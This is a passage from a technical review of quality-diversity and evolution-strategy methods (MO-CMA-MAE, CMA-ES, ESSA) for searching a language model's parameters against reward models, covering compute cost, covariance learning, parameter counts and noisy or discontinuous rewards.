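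Overcooked is the closest of the four to a search on reward models, and the only noisy one. When the two cooks run into each other, they may move at random, so the same map can produce different results. Zhao and Nikolaidis simulated each map four times, took the median difficulty and the average of each measure, and discarded the map if the variance of either measure exceeded 0.5. Sometimes more than half of a batch failed this check, so they changed the rule for choosing which solutions update CMA-ES.

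Noise can harm any archive that keeps the best result so far. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) gives the example of a sensor glitch that makes a slow robot controller look fastest, so it replaces a good one. In MO-CMA-MAE, noise can also distort the search distribution, which the algorithm learns from the rankings. MOME avoids this second problem because it makes random changes without learning a distribution.

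On Overcooked, MO-CMA-MAE scored only 2.7% higher than MOME and had the same coverage. Noise may explain why the gain was so small, but there are other possible reasons. The repair program can turn a small change in the inputs into a large change in the map, or into no change. The search also tried far fewer solutions than on the formula problems, and the maps may be unable to produce the play styles in the remaining cells. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but several would also apply to an assistant. Until someone runs the comparison on reward models, the Overcooked result is a better guide to what to expect than the large win on Rastrigin.

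### Later work and a rival formulation

No independent replication of MO-CMA-MAE appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2026) built its multi-objective archive for DNA, RNA and protein sequences on MOME and did not compare it with MO-CMA-MAE.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, replaced the archive with thousands of objectives. They spread a large number of target points, for example 10,000, over the space of measures. A solution with quality f, whose measures lie at distance d from a target, earns

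credit = f · e^(−d²/γ²),

where γ sets how quickly credit falls with distance. Each target counts only the best credit that any solution in the set earns for it. If one solution has quality 0.9 but lies at distance γ, it earns 0.33. A solution of quality 0.5 exactly on the target earns 0.5, so the target counts the second one. The search then adjusts a small set of solutions together to raise the total over all targets, or to raise the credit of whichever target is worst served. A smooth approximation of "best" and "worst" lets it follow gradients.

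One of the benchmarks resembles a search with a reward model. An image generator makes pictures, and a pretrained network called CLIP scores how well each picture matches a text prompt. With seven measures, the two smooth versions of the new method had the highest total quality over all cells, about 3,000, compared with 2,550 for the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis and 390 for a version of CMA-MAE that uses gradients. With two measures, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis led with 13,410, compared with 7,380 for the better of the two smooth versions.

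Sep-CMA-MAE, a gradient-free relative of MO-CMA-MAE that learns only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, had the weakest result, and that result matters most for black-box search. It filled 0.4% of the cells with two measures and 0.2% with seven, while the gradient version of CMA-MAE filled 15.9% and 0.9%. These results suggest that anyone who can compute gradients should use them, but they don't show how the full method would do with 30 parameters, because Sep-CMA-MAE had a single objective and searched a high-dimensional space.

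Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires gradients of both the quality score and the measures, which an assistant's text does not provide. Their method also has only one quality score, despite its many objectives. A developer could give each reward model its own set of targets, but then two specialists in each style, one very helpful and one very harmless, would satisfy every target. Adding a balanced assistant between them would not help the search meet its targets, although it would increase the hypervolume.

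### The budget in language-model terms

Suppose a developer copies one of the runs with 900,000 evaluations, using 100 prompts per solution and responses of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The assistant then has to generate

900,000 × 100 = 90 million responses,

90 million × 200 = 18 billion tokens.

NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated 18,370 tokens per second per GPU in a standard benchmark. At that speed, 18 billion tokens take 272 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of renting a B200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, at $9.52 an hour in late November, so generating the tokens would cost about $2,600. In the next round of the benchmark, Lambda, a cloud provider, was up to 9% faster on B200s than the previous best, which would lower the cost to about $2,400 at best.

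Companies' prices for generated text give a similar figure for small models and a much higher one for large models. The first three prices below come from Weights & Biases' *W&B Inference Pricing*, the next two from Mistral and the last from OpenAI.

| Model | Price per million generated tokens | Price of 18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | $0.10 | $1,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.22 | $3,960 |
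| Qwen3.6 27B | $3.60 | $64,800 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.60 | $10,800 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $7.50 | $135,000 |
| OpenAI chat-latest | $30.00 | $540,000 |

Each reward model also has to read every response together with its prompt. If the prompts average 100 tokens, that is 300 tokens per response, or 27 billion for each reward model. At Granite's input price of $0.05 per million tokens, a reward model of similar size would cost about $1,350 to run. The assistant itself has to read 9 billion tokens of prompts, for another $450. With two reward models, the whole run costs

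$1,800 + $450 + 2 × $1,350 = $4,950.

Scoring costs slightly more than generating the responses. Using a large closed model as the judge would make the total much higher. At OpenAI's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading the responses would cost $135,000 for each objective, and the judge's output would cost extra.

These prices assume that every request uses the same copy of the model. But the search would need a different version for each solution, which means 180 versions per generation if five emitters each produce 36 solutions. Switching between versions leaves a GPU idle part of the time, and running many adapters side by side slows it down, so the real cost would be higher. Long reasoning would also raise it. At 2,000 tokens per response, generation alone would cost $18,000 at Granite's price.

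$5,000 is a small sum for a company, but a proper comparison, with five trials each of MO-CMA-MAE and MOME, would cost about $50,000. A run of 80,000 solutions, as on Overcooked, would cost about $440 if it evaluated each solution once on the 100 prompts.

### Fewer cells and fewer evaluations

The runs on sphere, Rastrigin and the arm averaged 900 evaluations per cell. An assistant hardly needs 1,000 styles, so 200 cells might be enough. At the same rate, they would take 180,000 evaluations and cost about $990. The risk of using fewer cells is that different styles share one. If a cell covers responses of 100 to 300 words, slightly better 280-word answers may replace good 120-word ones.

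CMA-ES also needs enough evaluations to learn the shape of its distribution, however few cells there are. With 100 parameters, replacing 63% of the covariance matrix takes about 20,000 evaluations. In the original runs, each of the five emitters made 180,000, nine times that number. If all five shared 180,000 evaluations, each would make 36,000, less than twice that number, and restarts would discard part of what it learned. MO-CMA-MAE might then lose much of its advantage over random changes. With 30 parameters, replacing 63% of the matrix takes only about 2,000 evaluations, so a small budget is safer with fewer parameters.

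Starting new solutions from the most promising stored ones may not make up for a small budget. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated walking robot, with an archive that has a fixed capacity instead of cells. It found several features of a parent that predict whether its offspring will still be in the archive 1,000 generations later, but using those features to choose parents did not improve the search. In an archive of 4,096 solutions, a moderate preference for high-scoring parents gave a total score of 4.04 million, compared with 4.02 million for choosing at random. A strong preference cut the total score by 64% and the coverage from nearly 100% to 52%, while the best single score hardly changed.

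### Smaller prompt sets

Using ten prompts instead of 100 cuts both generation and scoring by 90%, but it makes lucky results more common. Suppose 900 equally good solutions land in one cell and each response's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. An average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the luckiest of the 900 solutions will look about 0.6 points better than it is. With ten prompts, it will look about 2 points better.

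The developer can rescore the stored solutions on new prompts at the end. With 100 prompts per solution, a full archive of 10,000 solutions needs only 1 million more responses. This exposes solutions that scored well by luck, but it cannot bring back the good ones they replaced. Rescoring during the search would help more, though *Extract-QD Framework* notes that one method of this kind only works when the archive is small enough to re-evaluate regularly. A small prompt set can also make the measures less accurate, which can put a solution in the wrong cell.

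### Stopping weak candidates early

CMA-ES in its basic form learns only from the better half of each generation, so spending 100 prompts on a clearly poor solution is wasteful. Jafari Fesharaki and colleagues divide each evaluation into two stages. The first gives every solution a cheap test under the same random conditions, so that luck affects them all in a similar way. Only the best go on to the full test. The cost of a generation, as a share of the usual cost, is

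τ + ρβ,

where τ is the relative cost of the cheap test, ρ is the share of solutions that go on, and β is the part of a full test that each of them still needs.

For the assistant, the first stage could test every solution on 20 of the 100 prompts, using the same random seeds. If half the solutions go on to answer the other 80, evaluation takes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the full computation, or 40% less. Jafari Fesharaki and colleagues saved about 25% of the computation on a radio problem with three parameters.

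Their problem had one combined score and no archive. In MO-CMA-MAE, a solution with low scores may still need a high rank because it is the first in its cell. The first stage therefore has to estimate the measures as well as the objectives, and rank solutions by hypervolume improvement instead of by their scores. If an estimate from 20 prompts places a response style in the wrong cell, the search may drop the only solution that would have filled an empty cell.

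### Cheap surrogate scorers

A smaller reward model reduces only the compute used for scoring. To reduce the compute used for generation as well, the developer would need a surrogate, a network that predicts the objectives and measures directly from the searched parameters. The surrogate could screen thousands of solutions with very little compute, and the assistant would generate responses only for the best ones.

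Rimon and colleagues show the danger of relying on such predictions alone. They ran MAP-Elites on sequences using only predicted scores, then checked the results with a separate evaluator that the search had never used. On two of three tasks, the true scores rose and then fell while the predicted scores kept rising. Penalising uncertain predictions was not enough to prevent this. Their own method also favoured sequences that a pretrained biological model rated as natural, and it used the same model to make the changes. Its true scores stayed higher and steadier.

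New sequences could not be checked during the search. A developer with a working assistant can test new solutions as the search runs, and could admit them to the archive only after a real evaluation. Errors in the surrogate would then waste some evaluations and hide some good solutions, but they could not fill the archive with solutions that score well only on the surrogate.

Using 200 cells, 50 prompts and two-stage evaluation together would cut the cost to 6% of the original, or about $300 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3.6 27B, the cost of generating responses would fall from $64,800 to about $3,900. Each of the five emitters would still try 36,000 solutions, which is ample for 30 parameters but probably too few for 300.

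## Which parts of a model can CMA-ES search, and how many parameters are too many?

The covariance matrix of CMA-ES has 5,050 distinct entries for 100 parameters, 32,896 for 256 and about 512 million for 32,000. The 512 million entries fit into about 2 GB of memory, but learning them is much harder than storing them. Replacing most of the matrix takes roughly 2n² evaluations for n parameters, which is about 130,000 for 256 parameters and 2 billion for 32,000. With 100 prompts per evaluation, 2 billion evaluations require 200 billion responses.

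Language models have billions of parameters, too many for CMA-ES to learn a full covariance matrix. A developer can use a simpler matrix, or freeze the model and search over a small set of numbers that changes its behaviour.

### What simpler covariance matrices keep and lose

With a diagonal matrix, CMA-ES keeps one variance per parameter. It can learn that one coefficient needs shorter steps than another, but not that two coefficients should change together. In the earlier example of two adapters that do nearly the same thing, the reward curves equally sharply along each coefficient, so both get the same variance and the cloud of samples stays round.

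Limited-memory variants store a few important directions m₁ to m_k and sample every other direction equally:

C = I + Σ mᵢ mᵢᵀ.

In the example, one stored direction along (1, −1) with a squared length of 99 makes the variance along that line 100 times the variance across it, which is exactly the right shape. The method is less efficient when many directions each need a different step length.

*Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of matrix in CMA-MAE, the single-objective relative of MO-CMA-MAE. It also tests a spherical sampling distribution of fixed width. Each run made 2 million evaluations. The table gives the objective summed over the archive, in millions, averaged over ten trials.

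| Covariance | Sphere, 100 parameters | Sphere, 1,000 | Arm, 1,000 | Minutes for arm, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.541 | 0.027 | 0.763 | 193 |
| 40 stored directions | 0.545 | 0.028 | 0.766 | 13 |
| Diagonal | 0.553 | 0.028 | 0.763 | 4 |
| Fixed and round | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.714 | 3 |

The full matrix gained nothing over the diagonal one. This is expected with 1,000 parameters, because a full matrix needs about 2 million evaluations and each of the five emitters had only 400,000. With 100 parameters, each emitter had 20 times as many evaluations as it needed, but the sphere objective treats every parameter separately, so there was less to gain from learning which ones should change together. The poor result of the fixed, round cloud is also ambiguous, because either its fixed shape or its fixed width could have caused it.

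Tjanaka and colleagues then trained neural networks with about 20,000 parameters to control four simulated walking robots. The diagonal and limited-memory versions beat a quality-diversity method that uses policy gradients on two robots, tied with it on one and did much worse on the fourth. The version that samples from a fixed, round cloud mostly did about as well as the other two. Each run took a million evaluations, which is practical when each is a short simulation.

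*Variable Metric Evolution Strategies for High-dimensional Multi-Objective Optimization* (Glasmachers, 2024) tests a limited-memory search that ranks solutions by hypervolume, on problems with two quadratic objectives. For 128 parameters, the method stores 18 directions, or 2,304 numbers, compared with 8,256 for a full covariance matrix. Glasmachers was surprised that it needed fewer evaluations than the full-matrix version, and he attributes this to the faster learning rates that a smaller matrix allows. On the hardest pair of functions, 20 solutions settled close to their ideal positions on the Pareto front after several hundred thousand evaluations.

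The time saved on matrix arithmetic matters little for a language model, because generating text for 2 million evaluations would take far longer than 193 minutes. A simpler matrix is useful only if it reduces the number of evaluations.

### Blending existing adapters

The smallest set of parameters is the one in the assistant example, the coefficients that blend several adapters:

W = W₀ + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + a_kΔ_k,

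where W₀ contains the frozen weights and each Δ is the change that one adapter makes. Six adapters with one coefficient each give six parameters. If each of five groups of layers has its own coefficients, there are 30, still few enough for CMA-ES to learn the full matrix.

Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, object that searches of this kind only combine existing models and do not learn new behaviour. A blend of a helpful adapter and a harmless one may never produce formal writing. A developer building an archive would therefore want adapters that change the measures as well as adapters that raise the objectives. Training one adapter for short answers and another for formal ones before the search would make the cells for those styles much easier to reach.

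### A robot policy with 8 to 384 parameters

TinyLoRA needs no collection of trained adapters. For each frozen weight matrix it takes the r strongest patterns, which a singular value decomposition supplies as U, Σ and V, and changes how they mix:

ΔW = U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

The matrices P are small, random and fixed. Only the coefficients v change, and several matrices or layers can share them, so the whole model may have only a handful of trainable parameters.

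Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used TinyLoRA to train a robot arm to carry objects higher while still completing its tasks. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into actions, and trained only the TinyLoRA parameters. They compared CMA-ES with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against others from the same starting position. The CMA-ES runs used a diagonal covariance matrix and 24 solutions per generation, for 128 or 256 generations.

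Training used two of ten simulated tabletop tasks, and the other eight were held out to test how much of the model's original ability survived. Before training, the model completed 96% of its attempts on those eight. Tcheng and Zhu measured style as the gain in carrying height divided by the normal spread of heights (about 22 mm on the trained tasks). They also shrank each finished update, multiplying all its coefficients by the same factor, until success on the held-out tasks rose to 90%. The last two columns below compare the methods at that success rate.

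| Parameters | CMA-ES as trained: style, held-out success | GRPO as trained: style, held-out success | CMA-ES style at 0.90 | GRPO style at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.20, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 1.70, 0.43 | 1.21, 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.44, 0.11 | 1.69, 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 96 | 4.83, 0.33 | 1.51, 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
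| 128 | 4.87, 0.31 | 1.78, 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 256 | 5.78, 0.24 | 2.93, 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 384 | 5.32, 0.28 | 3.16, 0.37 | 0.42 | 1.26 |

CMA-ES beat GRPO at every size on the score used for training. With 256 parameters, CMA-ES raised the carrying height by 120 mm on one trained task and 135 mm on the other, while GRPO raised it by 85 mm and 44 mm. Both versions still completed over 90% of attempts on those tasks. But on the held-out tasks, the CMA-ES version completed only 24% of attempts, compared with 54% for the GRPO version. After both updates were scaled back to 90%, GRPO kept more than three times as much of the new style as CMA-ES.

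GRPO overtakes CMA-ES at around 100 parameters. If held-out success is allowed to fall to 0.75, CMA-ES leads at every size up to 96 and GRPO leads at every size from 128. The exact crossing point is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. CMA-ES used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many episodes as GRPO, so its weakness at the larger sizes is not due to having less data. Its runs were still shorter, averaging 4.6 hours compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

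Tcheng and Zhu scaled all the updates to the same total change in the weights, to separate the direction of an update from its size. Style then grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.52 for GRPO and N^0.23 for CMA-ES. Going from 32 to 384 parameters multiplied the effect by about 3.6 for GRPO and 1.8 for CMA-ES. They suggest that a ranking of random changes gives less information about each direction as the number of directions grows, whereas a policy gradient also uses the probabilities of individual actions.

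The diagonal matrix may have contributed. TinyLoRA's coefficients multiply random matrices, so there is no reason to expect the important directions to line up with single coefficients. A full matrix could have represented those directions, but learning one for 256 parameters would have taken about 130,000 evaluations, and the run had 6,144. Tcheng and Zhu did not test a distribution with the same variance for every parameter, so their results do not show whether learning separate variances helped.

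CMA-ES ranked solutions by a score that did not depend on the eight held-out tasks. A multi-objective search could include success on a sample of other tasks as a separate objective, so that solutions that lost old abilities would add less hypervolume. For the assistant, this would mean adding, say, some arithmetic and coding questions to the 200 prompts.

### Prompt embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A continuous prompt is a set of artificial embeddings placed before the user's text, which need not match any real words. RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, uses 1,024 numbers per token, so a 50-token prompt has 51,200 parameters. A method called Black-Box Tuning reduces this number with a random matrix A:

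prompt = starting prompt + A z.

CMA-ES searches over z, which has 500 entries, and the matrix turns each z into a full prompt. Cai, Huang and He (2026) ran this method on seven language-understanding tests, with 16 training examples per class, in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*. It judged whether film reviews were positive with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for a handwritten prompt. It did not improve accuracy on a paraphrase test.

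To test whether the random matrix makes the search easier, they shortened the prompt to five tokens, or 5,120 parameters, so that CMA-ES could also search it directly. With 10,000 evaluations each, the direct search reached a lower training loss than the search through the random matrix on all seven tests, for example 0.025 compared with 0.041 on the paraphrase test.

The two searches ended about equally far from the starting prompt, and their solutions were about 1.4 times that distance apart. A triangle with those proportions has a right angle, so the searches had moved in almost perpendicular directions. Cai and colleagues conclude that improving the projected solution could take more work than searching the full space from the start. But two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. We would also expect these distances if good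 prompts lie in many directions, or if much of the movement did not affect the loss.

Glasmachers objects more generally to choosing a subspace in advance, because if the choice is poor, the search will never reach the Pareto front, however many evaluations it uses. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 51,200-dimensional space contains, on average, about 1% of the squared length of any given direction. It will probably contain some useful combination if many different directions improve the prompt, but little of the useful direction if there is only one.

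Cai and colleagues also searched all 51,200 parameters with a round cloud. The usual rule adapts the step size more slowly as the number of parameters rises, and they set it as if there were only 500. On most tests the search then matched the training loss of Black-Box Tuning within 5,000 evaluations. It did worse on new examples, but it beat Black-Box Tuning on all seven tests after they added a penalty for giving too little probability to the allowed answers. That comparison is uneven because they chose the best penalty strength for each test and did not add the penalty to Black-Box Tuning.

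The covariance matrix had little chance to help Black-Box Tuning, because with 500 parameters and the default settings, 5,000 evaluations replace only about 1% of the matrix.

These tests are also easier to search than an assistant's behaviour, because the answers are single words and the loss depends on their probabilities. A small change in the prompt therefore produces a small change in the loss, which isn't true for long responses scored by a reward model.

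### ESSA and the singular values of adapters

ESSA, the method of Korotyshova and colleagues, starts with LoRA, an adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix. The rank r is the narrow dimension of the two matrices. After a short round of ordinary training on example answers, ESSA decomposes each thin matrix into r patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. It then freezes the patterns and uses CMA-ES to change the strengths. The search can strengthen, weaken or reverse a learned pattern, but it cannot create a new one.

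With four adapted matrices per layer, the number of parameters is

layers × 4 × 2r.

For a model with 28 layers and rank 8, this gives 1,792 numbers, compared with about 5 million in the adapters themselves. The patterns from the first round of training help, but less than one might expect. On school mathematics problems with exact answers, CMA-ES raised accuracy from 77.7% to 83.8% with those patterns and to 82.3% with random patterns.

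On the same kind of problems, with rank 16 and a longer run, ESSA reached 86.7%. GRPO reached 82.3% when it trained the adapters and 87.0% when it trained the whole model. On a test of following precise instructions, ESSA scored 55.5%, compared with 48.3% for GRPO on the adapters and 69.2% for GRPO on the whole model.

Korotyshova and colleagues also trained the same singular values with GRPO. On harder mathematics problems, GRPO reached between 32% and 51%, while ESSA reached 72%. They conclude that searching with a population suits this small space better than following a policy gradient. However, at every rank, GRPO did best with the largest of the nine learning rates they tried, so an even larger one might have done better. In the robot experiments, where GRPO worked well on a few hundred parameters, the initial learning rate was usually several times higher.

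### ESSA against a reward model

Most of these tests check answers against fixed rules. The closest match to the assistant is an experiment with HelpSteer2, a dataset for training helpful assistants. In it, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses of Llama 3.1 8B. Before the search, the average reward on 500 held-out prompts was 1.815. The table shows the results after four hours on eight GPUs.

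| Adapter rank | Singular values searched | Reward with CMA-ES | Reward with GRPO | Responses scored for CMA-ES | Solutions tried | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 2.909 | 3.130 | 144,000 | 1,440 | 40 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 2.913 | 3.220 | 126,000 | 1,260 | 30 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 2.874 | 3.089 | 126,000 | 1,260 | 35 |

GRPO improved the model more than CMA-ES did at every rank, with CMA-ES achieving about 80% of GRPO's improvement. These figures do not fit the summary of *ESSA*, which says the method matches or exceeds GRPO on adapters. Korotyshova and colleagues report how they tuned GRPO's learning rate for the mathematics and instruction tasks but not for this one, so GRPO's lead might have been larger with tuning.

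Korotyshova and colleagues count samples as individual responses, each scored once. Every solution answered 100 prompts, so 144,000 responses are only 1,440 evaluations of whole solutions, which is the count that matters for an archive. The full MO-CMA-MAE runs made 900,000 evaluations by that measure. At ranks 8 and 16, GRPO used 163,840 scored responses, slightly more than CMA-ES.

The result is still encouraging for black-box search, because a population of about 40 and a few dozen generations were enough to raise a learned reward substantially without gradients. The search also changed the style of the responses. At rank 16, their average length rose from 626 to 745, compared with 722 for GRPO. An archive with length as a measure could have recorded such changes while keeping the shorter answers.

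On a second dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, and with a different reward model, ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO. When GPT-4o compared the two methods' responses, it rated 76% of the pairs as ties and preferred each method in 12%, so the higher reward did not correspond to a visible improvement.

### Why the covariance matrix hardly changed

In the rank-8 run, Hansen's default learning rates would have replaced about 0.02% of the covariance matrix in 40 generations, so the sampling distribution would have stayed almost perfectly round. CMA-ES contributed mainly its weighted average of the best solutions and its control of the step size.

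A direct comparison by Korotyshova and colleagues supports this. They ran several gradient-free methods on the same singular values with the same number of evaluations. One was a plain evolution strategy, which spreads its samples equally in all directions. Another was augmented random search, which tests random changes in opposite pairs and uses the difference in their scores to decide how to move.

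| Method | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Plain evolution strategy | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| Augmented random search | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| Pure random search | 84.2% | 63.6% |

CMA-ES came third on both, although it improved fastest at first. After about 2,000 evaluations, it scored 73% on the harder problems' validation set, compared with 52% for augmented random search. The step size is a more likely reason for that lead than the covariance matrix, which had barely begun to change. Korotyshova and colleagues used the same initial step size for CMA-ES everywhere but tuned the other methods for each task, so CMA-ES is still convenient for avoiding tuning.

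Labiad and colleagues used a diagonal version of CMA-ES to search still larger sets of parameters. One experiment varied every number in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 266,000 of these numbers. After 300 evaluations, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55.0% to 56.7%, averaged over five runs. A smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.6%. Another experiment searched 4,096 parameters of one attention layer. The diagonal version gained 0.5 points and a simple search that adapts only its step size gained 1.6, but each was run only two or three times.

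A clear practical advantage of black-box search at these sizes is that different machines can test different solutions at the same time. On 128 GPUs, ESSA brought a 32-billion-parameter model to a target accuracy in 20 minutes, while GRPO took 153 minutes. On 16 GPUs, the times were 206 and 394 minutes. Checking the answers took only 0.3% of the time in each ESSA step. Scoring them with reward models about as large as the assistant would take far longer, and this would reduce ESSA's advantage because it usually scores more responses than GRPO.

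### Searching billions of parameters without a covariance matrix

If a round cloud works on thousands of parameters, one might try it on all of them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did so with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each generation they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored them, and moved the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ.

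Here N is 30, εₙ is the random change in copy n, and α is the learning rate. Zₙ is copy n's reward, rescaled so that the 30 rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method stores only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the changes when needed.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3%. They used the same settings for their method on every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each.

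Korotyshova and colleagues later compared this method with ESSA on the same puzzle, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The two methods improved at about the same rate even though ESSA varied only about 1,800 parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a search will be.

One explanation is that the reward curves in only a few directions. Suppose that near the current weights, the reward rises steadily in one direction and no other direction matters. In each generation the update then moves by α, on average, in the useful direction. In every other direction it moves at random, with a typical size of α/√N. After T generations with d parameters,

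useful movement = αT,

random drift ≈ α √(dT/N).

With 7 billion parameters, 30 copies and 300 generations, the useful movement is 300α and the drift is about 265,000α, so nearly all of the change in the weights is random.

Whether this does harm depends on the curvature. If the reward falls away as a quadratic with curvature hᵢ in direction i, the drift lowers it on average by

½ · (α²T/N) · Σ hᵢ.

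Flat directions add nothing to the sum. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, the loss is the same for 10,000 parameters as for 7 billion. If all 7 billion directions had a curvature of 1, the loss would be 70 million times as large, and a population of 30 would not work.

Measurements by Cai and colleagues partly support this account. They computed gradients at 5,000 random prompts and estimated that the gradients varied in only about 250 independent ways, regardless of prompt length. But they measured this for prompts on short classification tests, not for an assistant's weights or for reward models.

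### Drift and forgetting

Random drift in a direction that does not matter for Countdown won't hurt the trained reward, but it can damage another ability that depends on that direction, such as translation or refusing dangerous requests. Tcheng and Zhu cite two 2026 papers on evolution strategies for language models that fit this prediction. Hoy, Wang and Pan found that evolution strategies changed the weights more than GRPO did and affected other tasks more broadly, at similar accuracy. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies make a model forget more of what it could do before.

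The formula also suggests that forgetting should get worse once the reward stops improving. The method rescales the rewards in every generation, so the updates do not shrink at that point. The parameters keep drifting, and the expected damage to other tasks grows in proportion to T. Stopping early limits the damage, and a population four times as large halves the drift. Shrinking the final update also helps. In the robot experiments with 256 parameters, applying GRPO's update at 60% strength kept half of its gain in height and brought success on the held-out tasks back from 54% to 93%.

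Searching fewer parameters should reduce the drift too. In the rank-16 run on HelpSteer2, CMA-ES changed the adapters by 2.4 times their original size, compared with 4.2 times for GRPO. But in the robot experiments with 32 or more parameters, CMA-ES changed the weights more than GRPO did, by an average of 186 units compared with 138. A small parameter set does not guarantee a small change, since a few coefficients can alter every layer at once.

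Searching fewer parameters also makes the archive easier to store and use. Saving 10,000 complete copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 160 TB at two bytes per parameter. Saving 10,000 lists of 2,048 singular values takes about 80 MB, and a server can switch between them without loading a new model.

### How many parameters are too many?

With a full covariance matrix, the number of parameters CMA-ES can search depends on the evaluation budget. An emitter with B evaluations can replace most of the matrix once if it searches at most about √(B/2) parameters. That limit is 27 parameters for the 1,440 evaluations of ESSA's rank-8 run, about 130 for the 36,000 evaluations per emitter in a reduced MO-CMA-MAE run, and 300 for the original 180,000. Restarts lower all of these limits.

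Beyond the limit, CMA-ES still works, but it samples from a nearly round cloud while controlling the step size well. It can learn a diagonal covariance matrix faster than a full one, which makes sense if the parameters have different natural scales, as the coefficients of strong and weak adapters might. There is less reason to expect a diagonal matrix to help with random mixtures such as TinyLoRA's coefficients. With thousands of parameters or more, the experiments on language models provide no evidence that learning a covariance matrix is worthwhile.

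Adding parameters can also make an archive harder to fill, regardless of the covariance matrix used. When Tjanaka and colleagues increased the number of parameters from 100 to 1,000 on the sphere problem, coverage fell from about 65% to 3% with all three adaptive matrices. On the arm problem, coverage stayed above 75%. The sphere's measures are sums of many parameters, so random changes to those parameters mostly cancel out. The length of an assistant's responses might depend strongly on one adapter coefficient, or only weakly on thousands of singular values.

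The case for CMA-ES is therefore strongest between about 10 and 100 parameters, where it can learn the full matrix and where it was competitive with GRPO on the robot. Even in that range, no experiment has shown that the learned covariance improves a search over a language model's behaviour. A simple test would be to run the same search over 30 to 100 blending coefficients twice, once as usual and once with C fixed so that samples spread equally in every direction. Each run of 20,000 evaluations would cost about $110 at the prices for an 8-billion-parameter model and two reward models.

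## What happens when reward scores are noisy, flat or discontinuous?

The rankings that guide CMA-ES are informative only if changes in the parameters affect the scores more than random noise does. With a language model, small changes often don't, and an archive that keeps the best score seen makes the problem worse.

### Why the score jumps

With greedy decoding, an assistant always picks its most probable next word. Suppose the top two words have scores of 5.00 and 4.90 before the model turns them into probabilities, and raising one blending coefficient by a shrinks the gap to 0.10 − 2a. The response and its reward stay the same until a reaches 0.05. Beyond that point the assistant picks the other word, everything after it can change, and the reward may drop from, say, 4 to 1.

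Averaging over 100 prompts breaks one large jump into many small ones at different values of a. The average may look like a slope over large changes in a, but it is jagged over small ones. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along a random line and plotted its accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles, using greedy decoding. Much of the variation came from jitter over distances far shorter than the changes their evolution strategy makes. They treat the jitter as random error, although rerunning the same weights would give the same score.

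Random decoding removes the jumps from the expected score. In the example, the first word has a probability of 52.5%, and raising a to 0.01 lowers it to 52.0%. If the two words lead to rewards of 4 and 1, the expected reward falls smoothly from 2.575 to 2.560. But each sampled response still scores either 4 or 1. Even the average over 100 such prompts would have a standard error of 0.15, ten times the change the search needs to detect.

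### Smoothing over parameter changes

An evolution strategy also smooths the score by trying many nearby settings. If f(θ) is the score at parameters θ, the average over Gaussian changes of size σ is

f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)], where ε ~ N(0, I).

If there is a single coefficient θ and the assistant passes a test only when θ is above zero, the score f is flat on both sides of zero and jumps at zero. The smoothed score is the share of samples centred on θ that land above zero, which rises gradually from 16% at θ = −σ to 50% at θ = 0 and 84% at θ = σ.

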